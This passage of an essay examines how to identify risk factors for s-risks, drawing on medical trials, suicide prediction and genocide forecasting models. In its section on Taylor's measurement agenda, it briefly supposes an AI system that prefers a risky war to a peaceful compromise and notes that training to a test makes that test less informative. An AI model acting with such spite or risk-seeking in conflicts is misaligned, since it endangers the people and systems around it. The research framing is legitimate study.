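Beta-carotene is a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables that the body turns into vitamin A. By the early 1980s, many observational studies had found less cancer, especially lung cancer, among people who ate more of it or had more of it in their blood. Some had measured diet or blood levels before anyone fell ill. Scientists also had a possible mechanism, because beta-carotene is an antioxidant and might protect cells from damage.

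The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study tested whether beta-carotene and vitamin E prevent lung cancer in 29,133 male smokers in Finland, aged 50 to 69. Researchers randomly assigned them to take beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or neither for five to eight years. In the results, published in 1994, the men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer than those who did not.

An American trial, CARET, tested beta-carotene combined with vitamin A in 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer because they smoked, had smoked or had been exposed to asbestos at work. The researchers stopped the treatment early, in January 1996, after finding 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths in the group taking the supplements. CARET could not show which supplement did the harm, but the Finnish trial had tested beta-carotene without vitamin A. In a third trial, about 22,000 American doctors,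 few of whom smoked, took beta-carotene or a placebo for an average of 12 years, and the beta-carotene made no difference to their rates of cancer.

The earlier studies have at least two possible explanations. People who eat many vegetables may smoke less or look after themselves better in other ways, which would be confounding. Or modest amounts in food may be harmless or even helpful, while large doses harm smokers' lungs. Under either explanation, acting on the association harmed the people it was supposed to help.

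### Fifty years of predicting suicide

Suicide research shows that identifying many risk factors may do little to improve prediction. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years, with 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance, no category of factor did much better than the rest, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

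Researchers had mostly kept testing the same kinds of factors, with five broad categories accounting for nearly 80% of the tests, and few studies examined several factors together. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about how well a good combination could predict outcomes, and Franklin and colleagues recommended moving to algorithms that combine many factors.

Combining risk factors does not seem to solve the problem of predicting suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a 2016 meta-analysis of 37 studies that combined at least two factors to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, about six times the 0.9% rate among the others. Yet about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had not been classified as high-risk.

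Clinicians' judgement was no better. In another meta-analysis, they had rated about 70% of the patients who went on to injure themselves after leaving hospital as not at risk. Teismann and colleagues conclude that machine learning, which looked promising at first, also does not predict suicide accurately enough for decisions about individuals. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a review in which, for most prediction models, at most 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

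Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. Imagine a test that correctly identifies 99% of the people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who will not. In a group where 20% will die by suicide, 96% of its positive results would be correct. Across the United States, where the rate is about 13 per 100,000 a year, only 1.3% would be correct. Over shorter periods, even more of the positive results would be wrong, because fewer deaths occur. Teismann and colleagues estimate that predicting suicide among patients leaving psychiatric hospital would produce about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

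Some clinicians have given up on prediction and instead ask what is driving a patient's crisis and what could change it. One way to find out is to invite patients to tell the story of how the crisis came about. A recent meta-analysis found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced suicide attempts when it included such an interview, but not otherwise. The comparison is between different programmes, so it does not prove that the interview caused the difference.

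### Weak predictors can be important causes

A factor can be worth removing from a population even if it barely helps predict what will happen to any one person. Hill's lecture includes an example from the London cholera epidemic of 1854. In the first weeks of the epidemic, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company whose water was polluted with sewage, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a company with cleaner water.

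Anyone who predicted a cholera death in every house with polluted water would have been wrong more than 99% of the time. But because the water was the cause, giving those houses clean water would have prevented about 66 of every 71 deaths. This would have worked without knowing everything else that determines who falls ill, which is needed to predict cholera in a particular house.

If Baumann's factors turned out to be poor at forecasting which societies will cause an s-risk, that would therefore not count against his proposal, because any outcome that rare would be hard to forecast even from its real causes. But this doesn't show that a factor that predicts badly is a cause, since most things that predict badly are not causes.

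### What carries over to s-risks

Medicine's most powerful tests need outcomes that researchers can count. Without cases of s-risks, researchers can't measure how much more common they are where a factor is present, or whether they become more common as the factor increases. Nor can anyone run a trial that ends in an s-risk or a safe future, and nothing assigns malevolent rulers to civilisations at random in the way that inheritance assigns gene variants to people.

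Hill thought doctors could sometimes draw a firm conclusion from a unique event. His example was a nickel refinery in Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when he would have expected one from national rates, and 11 died of nasal cancer, when he would have expected less than one. No man who joined after changes to the refinery in 1923 developed nasal cancer. Hill regarded this as proof of a grave hazard, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. The refinery was a unique workplace, but 27 of its men had died of these cancers, and researchers could compare men who had joined at different times. We have no such data for an s-risk that has not happened.

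We can still use three of Hill's viewpoints by asking whether there is a plausible mechanism, whether the condition could arise before the outcome, and whether it has similar effects on lesser harms in many different settings. Order in time mostly helps to rule candidates out. For instance, persecution of a minority may be an early stage of an atrocity rather than a separate cause of it. Judgments of plausibility are limited by what people know at the time. One essayist ridiculed the idea that vermin spread typhus, which later proved correct.

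Beta-carotene shows the limits of these three tests, because it passed all of them. It had a mechanism, some researchers measured it before the cancer appeared, and studies in many places had similar results. But those studies shared a weakness, because the people in them had chosen their own diets. Ten historians who study the same few dictators could likewise all make the same mistake, so agreement about a risk factor for s-risks should count most when it comes from methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways.

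Hill's advice about when to act carries over more easily, since it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because restricting a safe drug would do little harm. He wanted fair evidence before replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food they enjoyed. By this standard, a plausible argument might be enough to justify filtering vengeful behaviour out of an AI system's training data, if doing so takes few resources and has no serious side effects. Stopping humanity from settling space would require far better evidence than anyone has.

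## Finding risk factors for outcomes that have never happened

No s-risk has ever happened, so evidence about risk factors has to come from other sources. Researchers can study smaller disasters, work out what any s-risk would require, compare imagined scenarios, borrow lists of factors from other fields, or measure properties of existing systems.

### Genocide and political collapse

Genocide is probably the closest thing on record to an agential s-risk. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out why some led to mass murder when most did not. In 35 of them, a government or a rival force committed genocide or politicide (trying to destroy a group because of its politics). Harff compared conditions in these cases a year before the killing began with conditions in the other 91. Epidemiologists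 often use this design, called a case-control study, for rare diseases.

Her final model has six factors. The odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of genocide.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Probability of genocide with this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 | 9.0% |
| An earlier genocide since 1955 | 3.39 | 9.0% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 | 7.0% |
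| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 6.9% |
| Ruling elite with an ideology that justifies persecuting some group | 2.55 | 6.9% |
| More upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | 4.7% |

Harff estimated that a country already in crisis had a 2.8% probability of genocide with none of these factors and a 90% probability with all six. This gives little support to Baumann's view that risk factors are much worse in combination, because the method largely guarantees such a result. Harff used logistic regression, which multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio for each factor present unless the researcher adds an interaction term. Multiplying the odds by all six ratios takes 2.8% to about 90%, regardless of what happened in countries that had all six factors. Iraq was the only country with all six in 2001.

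The model flagged 26 of the 35 genocides, but also 25 of the 91 cases without one, so about half of its alarms were false. It missed Chile in 1973 and Afghanistan in 1978. Harff had fitted the model to these same cases after trying many alternatives, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Some of Harff's most useful results are negative. She found that ethnic diversity had no effect on the likelihood of genocide, though scholars had often named it as a precondition. Someone who listed risk factors from plausible stories alone would probably have included it.

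Other researchers have questioned factors that made the list. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that the model gives no usable forecast without adjustments, and refers to two of the factors, earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite, as warning signs "previously thought to be important". *Recoding and Reassessing the Ethnicity of Elites* (2015) proposes a different way to code the elite's ethnicity and reports that a simple two-variable comparison is inconsistent with the claim that minority elites are more prone to genocide. With only 35 genocides to learn from, how researchers classify a few governments may determine whether a factor seems to matter.

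Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied an earlier step, which is how stable countries get into a crisis in the first place. They took 117 onsets of civil war, democratic breakdown and similar crises between 1955 and 2003. For each onset, they chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time, which gave 351 comparisons, and they looked at conditions two years before the crisis. Four variables were enough to classify about 80% of both groups correctly:

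- the type of government
- infant mortality
- whether the state discriminated against a minority
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts

The type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitter, winner-take-all politics as in full autocracies. One objection was that the data on such politics partly reflect low-level violence, so the model might be using early violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and his co-authors added separate measures of unrest to check this, and the result barely changed. Measures of hostility as a risk factor for s-risks would need a similar check.

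They also tested how well the model would have forecast crises from 1995 to 2004, using weights estimated only from earlier data. Of the 21 crises in that period, 18 began in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But countries in the riskiest fifth stayed stable on 233 other occasions, so only about 7% of the model's warnings were right.

The test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004* reports that a later re-examination found the model significantly less accurate after the original test period, and that the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to have changed. If they can change that much within a few years, we should be very cautious about assuming that the same causes would apply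 to civilisations with technology nobody has built.

Comparing Harff's results with those of Goldstone and colleagues shows that a factor can have opposite effects at different stages. Autocracies were less likely than factional partial democracies to fall into crisis, but once in crisis they were more likely than democracies to commit genocide. Studying only one stage would give a misleading answer about whether autocracy is dangerous overall.

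### Warnings about current countries

Researchers at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries every year by their risk of a new mass killing. The project defines a mass killing as an armed group killing at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. In the latest results, from December 2025, India ranked fourth of 168 countries, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. India was the highest-ranked country not already experiencing large-scale violence.

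A 7.5% chance is high, because new mass killings begin in only about 1% of countries each year. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* points out that a model could therefore be about 99% accurate, but useless, by always forecasting that none will happen. As with suicide, it is more useful to ask how many real cases a model identifies and how many false alarms it gives.

The project's model uses more than 30 variables to find countries that resemble those where mass killings began in the past. Zee News' *भारत में बढ़ सकती है हिंसा और मॉब लिंचिंग की घटनाएं* reports the researchers' warning that these variables need not cause mass killings. For instance, countries with large populations have had more mass killings, but a large population does not itself cause violence. In the work on instability, infant mortality is probably also a marker rather than a cause, because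 it reflects general living standards. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) tested published forecasts of genocide and found them reasonably accurate, but they say their article is about predicting genocide, not explaining it.

The United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014) takes a less statistical approach. It lists 14 risk factors, eight for atrocity crimes in general and six for particular crimes, with indicators for them. The general factors include weak state institutions, a motive, the capacity to carry out atrocities and the absence of anything that might prevent them. The list includes things that are hard to put in a dataset, such as whether a militia is preparing to attack. But the framework does not weight the factors, and an analyst could find several of them in almost any troubled country. Some factors, such as signs of an intent to destroy a group, may be early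 stages of the crime rather than conditions that precede it.

In later remarks published by the Auschwitz Institute, Harff said that researchers do "fine" at risk assessment but not at early warning, which means following events day by day to see whether skirmishes are turning into genocide.

The atrocity studies are therefore good evidence that researchers can identify dangerous conditions in advance, but weaker evidence about which conditions would make s-risks likely. Harff deliberately left the number of deaths out of her definition of genocide, so it covers both the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran and the deaths of at least 1.9 million people in Cambodia. Her risk factors concern whether a genocide begins, not how large it becomes, and size could matter more for s-risks. Nearly all the genocides she studied also happened during or soon after political upheaval, whereas a ruler secure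 enough to make others suffer for thousands of years would not be in a crisis.

### Factory farming

For incidental s-risks, factory farming is probably a better comparison than genocide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that the rise of factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering ever on Earth. The number of land animals killed for meat grew from about 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. The human population roughly doubled in that time, so the number killed per person more than tripled.

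Harff's factors would have given almost no warning of this, because factory farming spread through stable, peaceful democracies that traded freely with one another.

One of Harff's factors, exclusionary ideology, carries over to some extent. She quotes the sociologist Helen Fein, who describes the victims of genocide as people whom an ideology places outside the "universe of obligation". She notes that in the nineteenth century Australia and the United States had democratic institutions for their white majorities but ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples. Cingranelli and Mark (2026), in *Atrocities Are Not Limited to Autocratic Countries*, also stress that atrocities occur in democracies as well as autocracies.

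Factory farming also suggests risk factors that are not in Harff's model, such as victims who cannot defend their interests, a product that is cheaper when producers treat the victims worse, and technology that lets a few workers control very large numbers of victims. But a single case can't show which of these conditions mattered most. To find out, researchers could compare countries where intensive farming spread at different speeds, or ask why some countries banned certain cages earlier than others.

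We can also use this history to test any proposed list of risk factors, by asking whether the list would have identified the conditions that led to factory farming. Risk factors derived only from genocides would not have. That would be a serious flaw in a list that claims to cover all s-risks, though it is not a flaw in Harff's study, because she did not set out to identify those conditions.

### What any s-risk requires

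We can ask what has to be true for an s-risk to happen, instead of looking for similar events. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* begins with the idea that somebody must be able to cause astronomical suffering and willing to cause or at least risk it. It then divides each requirement into parts.

Ability depends on how many agents there are and how much control they have over the long-term future. Willingness matters only if willing agents have power, so the next question is how powerful they are compared with everyone else. For example, agents who want others to suffer can gain power only if they exist and acquire influence. Whether they exist may depend on which ideas spread, how people grow up and how developers train AI systems, and whether they acquire influence may depend on safeguards against them. Breaking down a very general requirement in this way produces specific questions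 that people could investigate.

This method does not depend on a list of scenarios, so it also covers ones nobody has imagined. If an s-risk requires some agent's ability and willingness, then removing either would prevent it, however it might have come about. The essay claims that its basic division is exhaustive if we treat nature as an agent or leave natural suffering aside.

But a division can be exhaustive only because it is very general. When the essay gets more specific, its lists end with entries such as "Other things", which may include whatever turns out to be most important. The method also doesn't show how much each part matters. "Someone must be willing to cause the suffering" is true of both factory farming and genocide, but in factory farming consumers want cheap meat and in genocide a government wants people dead, so the two problems need different solutions.

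Decomposition is most useful when we combine it with history. With factory farming, we can ask whether people became more willing to let animals suffer or just became able to raise far more of them. If their willingness stayed about the same, that would suggest that better technology can make a society's existing indifference much more dangerous. That would be a reason to study indifference even in societies where it currently does little harm.

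### Counting across scenarios

Another approach is to write down many different scenarios and see how often each factor plays a part. Here is a small example with seven scenarios. A dash means the factor has no obvious effect.

| Scenario | Malevolent leaders | Space colonisation | Indifference | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers run simulations whose inhabitants suffer | – | More severe | More likely | – |
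| An industry exploits artificial minds | – | More severe | More likely | More severe |
| Settlers take wild animals to other planets | – | Necessary | More likely | – |
| A sadistic dictator gains permanent power | Necessary | More severe | – | – |
| One side in a war carries out terrible threats | More likely | More severe | – | More likely |
| Fanatics create a hell for their enemies | – | More severe | – | More likely |
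| Animals suffer on planets that already have life | – | Could help | More severe | – |

Space colonisation makes six of the seven scenarios worse, indifference four, hostility three and malevolent leaders two. By this count, space colonisation looks like the most important factor.

However, colonisation works in much the same way in five of those six scenarios, by making room for more beings who can suffer. If computers on Earth could run as many minds as anyone would ever want, colonisation would add much less to the danger in most of these scenarios. Hostility affects only three scenarios, but in three ways. It stops an industry and its critics from striking a deal, makes wars escalate, and gives people a motive to punish their enemies. If we were wrong about one of these, the other two could still be true. A useful count should therefore include independent mechanisms as well as scenarios.

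The number of scenarios is also easy to distort, even by accident. If we counted the industry that exploits artificial minds as ten scenarios, one for each of ten smaller industries, indifference would play a part in 13 of 16 scenarios instead of 4 of 7, although we would have learned nothing new. Weighting each scenario by its probability and severity would solve this problem, but we would have little need to count scenarios if we knew those numbers.

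A more basic worry is that the same few people have imagined most of the scenarios. They tend to read the same papers and fiction, so a factor may appear in all their scenarios because it interests them. Researchers can estimate how many scenarios have been missed by asking two groups to make lists separately and comparing the lists. If each group lists 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's scenarios. If it also found half of all the others, there are about 40 scenarios in total, and the groups have listed 30 of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations.

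The estimate will be too low if the groups think alike. If 18 scenarios were on both lists, the estimate would be only about 22, even if there were hundreds that neither group could imagine. So it would help to include people who know about different kinds of harm, such as slaughterhouse inspectors, prison historians and computer security experts. They might describe scenarios in less technical detail, but they would be less likely to share the blind spots of people who already work on s-risks.

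### Lists from other fields

People who study different dangers have already listed general risk factors. Graham and colleagues identified twelve contributing factors for the International Risk Governance Council, several of them psychological, social or economic. The twelve include technological advances, loss of safety margins, positive feedback, unequal access to information, conflicts over interests and values, perverse incentives and malicious motives.

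Four of these are close to Baumann's factors. Technological advances and malicious motives are almost the same as two of his 2022 factors, conflicts over values resemble his concern about hostility, and perverse incentives are one reason people might fail to prevent an s-risk. The overlap is mildly encouraging because the Council was not trying to explain s-risks. But a list general enough to cover most emerging risks was likely to overlap with his, so this does not show that the factors would cause s-risks.

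The other entries may be more useful, because they suggest questions that a list made for s-risks might overlook. One is positive feedback, in which a change encourages more of the same change. We could ask whether an industry that causes suffering would become richer as it grew and use the money to prevent regulation. Another is unequal access to information, which suggests asking whether outsiders could tell that the minds inside a company's computers were suffering.

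A generic list of risk factors is useful for prompting ideas, but it is poor evidence. Almost any disaster involves conflicting interests of some kind, so it is hard to imagine a case that would show they are irrelevant. To avoid this, researchers need to define in advance what counts as an example of each factor. Harff did this for ideologies by writing down which doctrines she would include. She counted strict Marxism-Leninism, for example, but not state socialist governments that tolerated some independent organisations. A second team then coded the countries independently and settled the differences by consulting further sources. Because Harff's rules are written down, people who disagree with them can check whether different rules would change the result.

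### Measuring systems that already exist

We may be able to observe the systems that could cause an s-risk, even though we cannot observe an s-risk itself. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk to look for properties that would make AI systems more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. She calls these "s-risk conducive properties".

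Some risk factors for conflict involving AI systems are dangerous capabilities, such as being able to fight on a large scale. Others are the lack of abilities that would help prevent conflict, such as finding a compromise that benefits both sides. The rest are tendencies, including spite, vengefulness and a willingness to take risks. An AI system that likes risk might prefer a war with a small chance of total victory to a peaceful division of resources, even if it did not want to hurt anyone.

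The plan has three stages. Researchers first describe a property and explain why it would increase s-risks, then develop ways to measure it, and finally change how a system is trained or instructed to see whether the property becomes stronger or weaker. For instance, they could train a model to behave spitefully in a simple game and test whether it also becomes spiteful in other situations. Researchers who study genocide cannot run such experiments. The experiments can show what causes spite in an AI system, but not how much spite would contribute to an s-risk.

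The main problem, as Taylor acknowledges, is that researchers want to know how a powerful AI system would behave in a conflict with another powerful system, but they can't reproduce such a conflict realistically and may never be able to. They can check only whether a measurement predicts behaviour in less dangerous situations. The measurement is more credible if several different tests give similar results and small changes in wording don't alter them. But a system that behaves well in every situation researchers can set up might still behave badly in a real conflict.

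Risk factors can also be hard to define. Taylor wants to distinguish excessive punishment from the ordinary enforcement of rules, because a system that never punished anyone might invite exploitation. A test that treated all punishment as dangerous could encourage developers to remove something useful. Developers also face a trade-off between measuring a property and correcting it, because training a system to do well on a test makes the test much less informative about how the system behaves elsewhere.

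Taylor thinks the work may be more valuable for the skills researchers gain than for any particular measurement. That seems sensible for now. Measurements of current systems are better evidence of how those systems behave than imagined scenarios are, but it is unclear how much we can learn from them about more advanced systems.

### Criteria for a reliable risk factor

Each method has weaknesses that another can partly make up for. Atrocity studies use real outcomes but may not apply to s-risks, while decomposition applies to s-risks but uses no outcomes. A factor is more credible if several methods point to it, as long as they do not all rest on the same assumption. Six criteria help in judging a candidate:

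- **Causal mechanism.** Someone can explain each step between the factor and the suffering, and say what would interrupt it.
- **Presence in analogues.** Smaller disasters are more common or more severe where the factor is present, in comparisons that include places where no disaster happened.
- **Breadth over scenarios.** The factor matters in many different scenarios, preferably through several independent mechanisms.
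- **Stable direction.** More of the factor makes the outcome worse in nearly all circumstances.
- **Measurability.** People who apply the same written definition separately will agree about whether the factor is present, without knowing whether a disaster followed.
- **Changeability.** There is some practical way to increase or reduce the factor.

The last criterion is about usefulness rather than truth. Goldstone and his co-authors note that other researchers have linked civil war to mountainous terrain, which governments cannot change. They are more hopeful about political institutions but warn that reform can itself be destabilising, because countries often pass through a dangerous intermediate stage on the way to democracy.

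A factor need not do equally well on every criterion. But without a plausible mechanism, it is at best a marker, and if its direction is unstable, acting on it could make things worse. If nobody can measure the factor, we may never discover that we were wrong about it.

Two of Baumann's factors show how the criteria work in practice:

| Criterion | Malevolent leaders | Space colonisation |
|---|---|---|
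| Causal mechanism | Strong for deliberate harm | Strong for severity |
| Presence in analogues | Suggestive | Weak |
| Breadth over scenarios | Fairly narrow | Very broad |
| Stable direction | Fairly stable | Disputed |
| Measurability | Poor at present | Good |
| Changeability | Moderate | Low, except for timing and rules |

The case that malevolent leaders are a risk factor rests mainly on the mechanism and direction of their effect. A sadistic ruler with advanced technology could cause vast suffering, and there are probably few situations in which having such a ruler would reduce it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are striking historical examples, but the best statistical studies provide no direct support, because neither Harff's model nor the instability model includes a variable for leaders' personalities. Researchers could test this by rating how malevolent the leaders in Harff's 126 cases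 were, using only information from before any killing began, and checking whether the ratings improve Harff's model.

The biggest practical obstacle to using malevolence as a risk factor is measuring it, because malevolent people have good reason to hide it. The factor is also narrow, since malevolent leaders matter in the seven scenarios only when somebody causes suffering on purpose. Malevolence is therefore a reasonably reliable risk factor for agential s-risks, but we should not treat it as a measure of s-risks in general.

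Space colonisation has almost the opposite strengths. It is easy to measure, since we can count the people and artificial minds living beyond Earth, and it could increase the severity of most kinds of s-risk. But it has no close historical comparisons. European settlers committed genocide against indigenous peoples who resisted them, which Harff mentions as a distinct historical type, but most planets probably have no inhabitants. Factory farming may be a better guide, because it shows that greater capacity can multiply a harm that society already tolerates.

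The main problem with space colonisation as a risk factor is that it could make outcomes better or worse, since it would multiply whatever kind of life a civilisation creates. It would also be hard to stop for long if it became cheap and profitable. A narrower factor, such as settling space before anyone can enforce rules against cruelty there, would have a clearer direction and be easier to change. It would be harder to measure, because researchers would have to agree on what counts as enforcement, but they could start with a concrete test, such as whether an independent inspector has the right and the means to visit a settlement.

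## From risk factors to robust interventions

Baumann wants risk factors to help people decide what to do about s-risks. But a condition can make many futures worse and still be a poor priority, for instance because nobody knows how to change it. Baumann does not set out the argument for acting on risk factors step by step, but it seems to need five premises.

| Premise | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
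|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many scenarios share the factor | Counts across scenarios, and breakdowns of what any s-risk requires |
| Causation | Changing the factor changes expected severity | Mechanisms, studies of genocide and political collapse, experiments on AI systems |
| Leverage | Some available action changes the factor enough to matter | Trials and campaigns that tried to change a known cause |
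| Side effects | The action does not raise other risks by as much as it lowers these | Cases where a well-meant action did harm |
| Comparison | The total gain is larger than the same effort would achieve on a single scenario | Estimates of how expected severity divides between scenarios, and of how many people already work on each problem |

For a small change in a factor, the gain from an action is roughly

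gain = ΔF × m − h

Here ΔF is how far the action lowers the factor, which depends on leverage. The term m is how much expected severity falls for each unit the factor is lowered, and it is large only if the factor is an important cause, usually in many scenarios. The term h is any expected severity the action adds in other ways. The action is worth choosing if the gain exceeds what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

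Because ΔF and m are multiplied, a large value of one cannot make up for a zero in the other. The drugs raised HDL cholesterol substantially (a large ΔF), but this apparently did little to prevent heart attacks, so m was close to zero.

Baumann's explanations of how each s-risk factor would work support breadth and causation, while counting scenarios supports only breadth. Harff's study of genocide is only weak evidence about causation, because she could observe governments but not change them. None of this shows that anyone can reduce hostility or keep sadists out of office. S-risk research has tested leverage less than the other premises, but medicine has a lot of evidence about it.

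### The 40% threshold

A targeted intervention acts on one scenario or mechanism, while a broad one acts on a condition that many scenarios share. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew a similar distinction. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* refines his distinction by separating the number of steps between an action and its effect from the number of paths between them.

Broad interventions are most robust when they have many paths to success and few steps in each. If a path needs five steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole path works about 17% of the time. With three independent paths like this, the chance that at least one works is about 42%. A law that let inspectors visit every large computing centre might be an example of an intervention with many paths and few steps, since it could interrupt many different ways of making artificial minds suffer.

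Now suppose a targeted action would halve the expected severity of one scenario, and a broad action that takes the same effort would cut the expected severity of every scenario by 20%. If the one scenario accounts for a share q of the total, the targeted action does more good only if

q/2 > 20%, which means q > 40%

The targeted action reduces expected severity more than the broad one when its scenario's share of the total exceeds the broad percentage cut divided by the targeted percentage cut. If the broad action cut severity by 5% across all scenarios and the targeted action cut it by 50% in its own scenario, the targeted action would be better whenever that scenario accounted for more than 10% of expected severity.

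In the earlier invented example, scenarios A, B and C contribute 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 to a total of 1.6. Halving C removes 0.5, while cutting every scenario's contribution by 20% removes 0.32, so the targeted action looks better. But if there is also a scenario D that contributes 2.0, the total is 3.6 and the broad action removes 0.72. Halving C still removes only 0.5, so a planner who overlooked D would choose the less effective action.

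Unlisted scenarios favour broad work because they reduce the share of expected severity that any known scenario can account for, and because a targeted action will reach them only by luck. In this example, the broad action removes more expected severity than the targeted one once unlisted scenarios account for more than 36% of the total. Even if the broad action worked less well on unlisted scenarios and cut D by only 10%, it would remove 0.52 in total, slightly more than the targeted action.

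The 20% figure is the weak point, because I know of no action that would plausibly reduce every s-risk by that much. A vague plan can seem to help with all of them just because nobody has worked out what it would do in any particular case. Broad work needs at least a rough estimate of how much it would change the risk factor.

### Two meanings of "robust"

People call an intervention robust either because it does well across many scenarios or because it does well under many assumptions about probabilities or what matters morally. An intervention can be robust in one sense but not the other.

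Preventing space settlement would limit the severity of most s-risks, so it would help in many scenarios. But people who hope for a vast, flourishing civilisation would consider it a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if one group lobbied governments against space exploration and another lobbied for it, their efforts might cancel out, and both could have done better by agreeing on a compromise. Training AI systems not to be spiteful helps in relatively few scenarios, but hardly any moral view would object to it.

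Choosing an action that works across many scenarios protects against some mistakes about their probabilities. If it cuts the expected harm from every scenario by 20%, it cuts the total by 20%, whichever scenarios turn out to be likely. But a mistake about mechanism could still affect all of them. If hostility does not lead to vast suffering in the way Baumann thinks, an action against hostility could achieve less than expected in every scenario.

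The Center's guide also argues from moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct may prefer an action that is good on many views to one that is best on the view they find most likely. Severe suffering is bad on most moral views, even though they differ about what is good, so reducing s-risks is a strong candidate for such an action. Others use similar reasoning to defend preventing human extinction, because survivors could keep reflecting on morality and correct their mistakes. The Center replies that s-risks also tend to occur in futures no longer controlled by ordinary human values, so preserving the chance to correct mistakes is not a reason to favour work on extinction over work on s-risks.

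I find this argument persuasive about what to aim for, but it is much less useful for deciding how to achieve it, because people who agree that a galaxy full of torture would be terrible may still disagree about every proposal for preventing it.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, a formal method for choosing robust actions, and described it in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts using this method start with the available actions and look for the conditions under which each would turn out badly. In a conventional analysis, they would instead start with a best estimate of the probabilities and look for the action with the highest expected value.

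Analysts list the possible actions and the important things they are unsure about. A computer then simulates each action in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, which differ in the values of the uncertain quantities. In each future, the analysts calculate each action's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best available action. They look for an action whose regret is small in most futures, find out what the futures where it fails have in common, and try to redesign it to do better in those, then run the simulations again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for climate change.

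The choice between the targeted and the broad action shows how regret works. Suppose planners can agree only that C accounts for between 5% and 60% of expected severity. The table shows the share of total expected severity that each plan would remove, assuming half the effort has half the effect.

| C's share of the total | Targeted action | Broad action | Half the effort on each |
|---|---|---|---|
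| 5% | 2.5% | 20% | 11.25% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Largest regret | 17.5 points | 10 points | 8.75 points |

The broad action has a lower maximum regret than the targeted one, and splitting the effort between them lowers it slightly further. But this result depends on the range of futures the planners consider. If C might hold as much as 90% of the total, the broad action's maximum regret would be 25 points, higher than the targeted action's.

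Robust decision making would be hard to apply fully to s-risks because it needs a model that connects actions to outcomes, and nobody has a credible one. It also can't test an action in a future the model can't represent, so scenarios nobody has listed remain a problem. Even without a computer model, it is still useful to search for the conditions under which a favourite plan fails.

### The common risk factor approach

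Dentists have made much the same argument as Baumann. In 2000, Aubrey Sheiham and Richard Watt proposed a "common risk factor approach", in which health services would work together on the shared causes of disease. Dental health campaigns had often run separately from campaigns against other diseases, although bad diet, smoking, heavy drinking and poor hygiene contribute to oral disease and many other illnesses.

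The approach became very influential. Twelve years after proposing it, Watt and Sheiham (2012) complained in *Integrating the common risk factor approach into a social determinants framework* that dental policymakers applying it had concentrated on individual habits and largely ignored the social conditions behind them. They describe "lifestyle drift", in which policymakers begin by acknowledging that poverty and working conditions affect health but end up giving advice about brushing and sugar.

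They think this fails because people's circumstances shape their habits. Advice can change behaviour for a while, but the change very rarely lasts if the circumstances stay the same. Advice may also widen the gap between rich and poor, because people with more money and control over their lives find it easier to follow.

The main problem was that the usual way of reducing sugar consumption did not reduce it for long. Breadth and causation were less of a problem, because sugar does damage teeth and contribute to other diseases.

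### Trials that tried to change several causes

Heart disease is a harder test of leverage, because researchers have tried to change several of its causes at once in randomised trials.

One of the most ambitious trials was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Researchers recruited 12,866 American men aged 35 to 57 whose smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol put them at high risk. They randomly assigned half the men to a programme that included drugs for high blood pressure, counselling to stop smoking and advice about diet. The other men went to their usual doctors.

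*Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (1982) reports the trial's outcome. Over an average of seven years, 17.9 per 1,000 men in the programme died of coronary heart disease, compared with 19.3 per 1,000 of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference of about 7%. Deaths from all causes were slightly more common in the programme, at 41.2 per 1,000 against 40.4.

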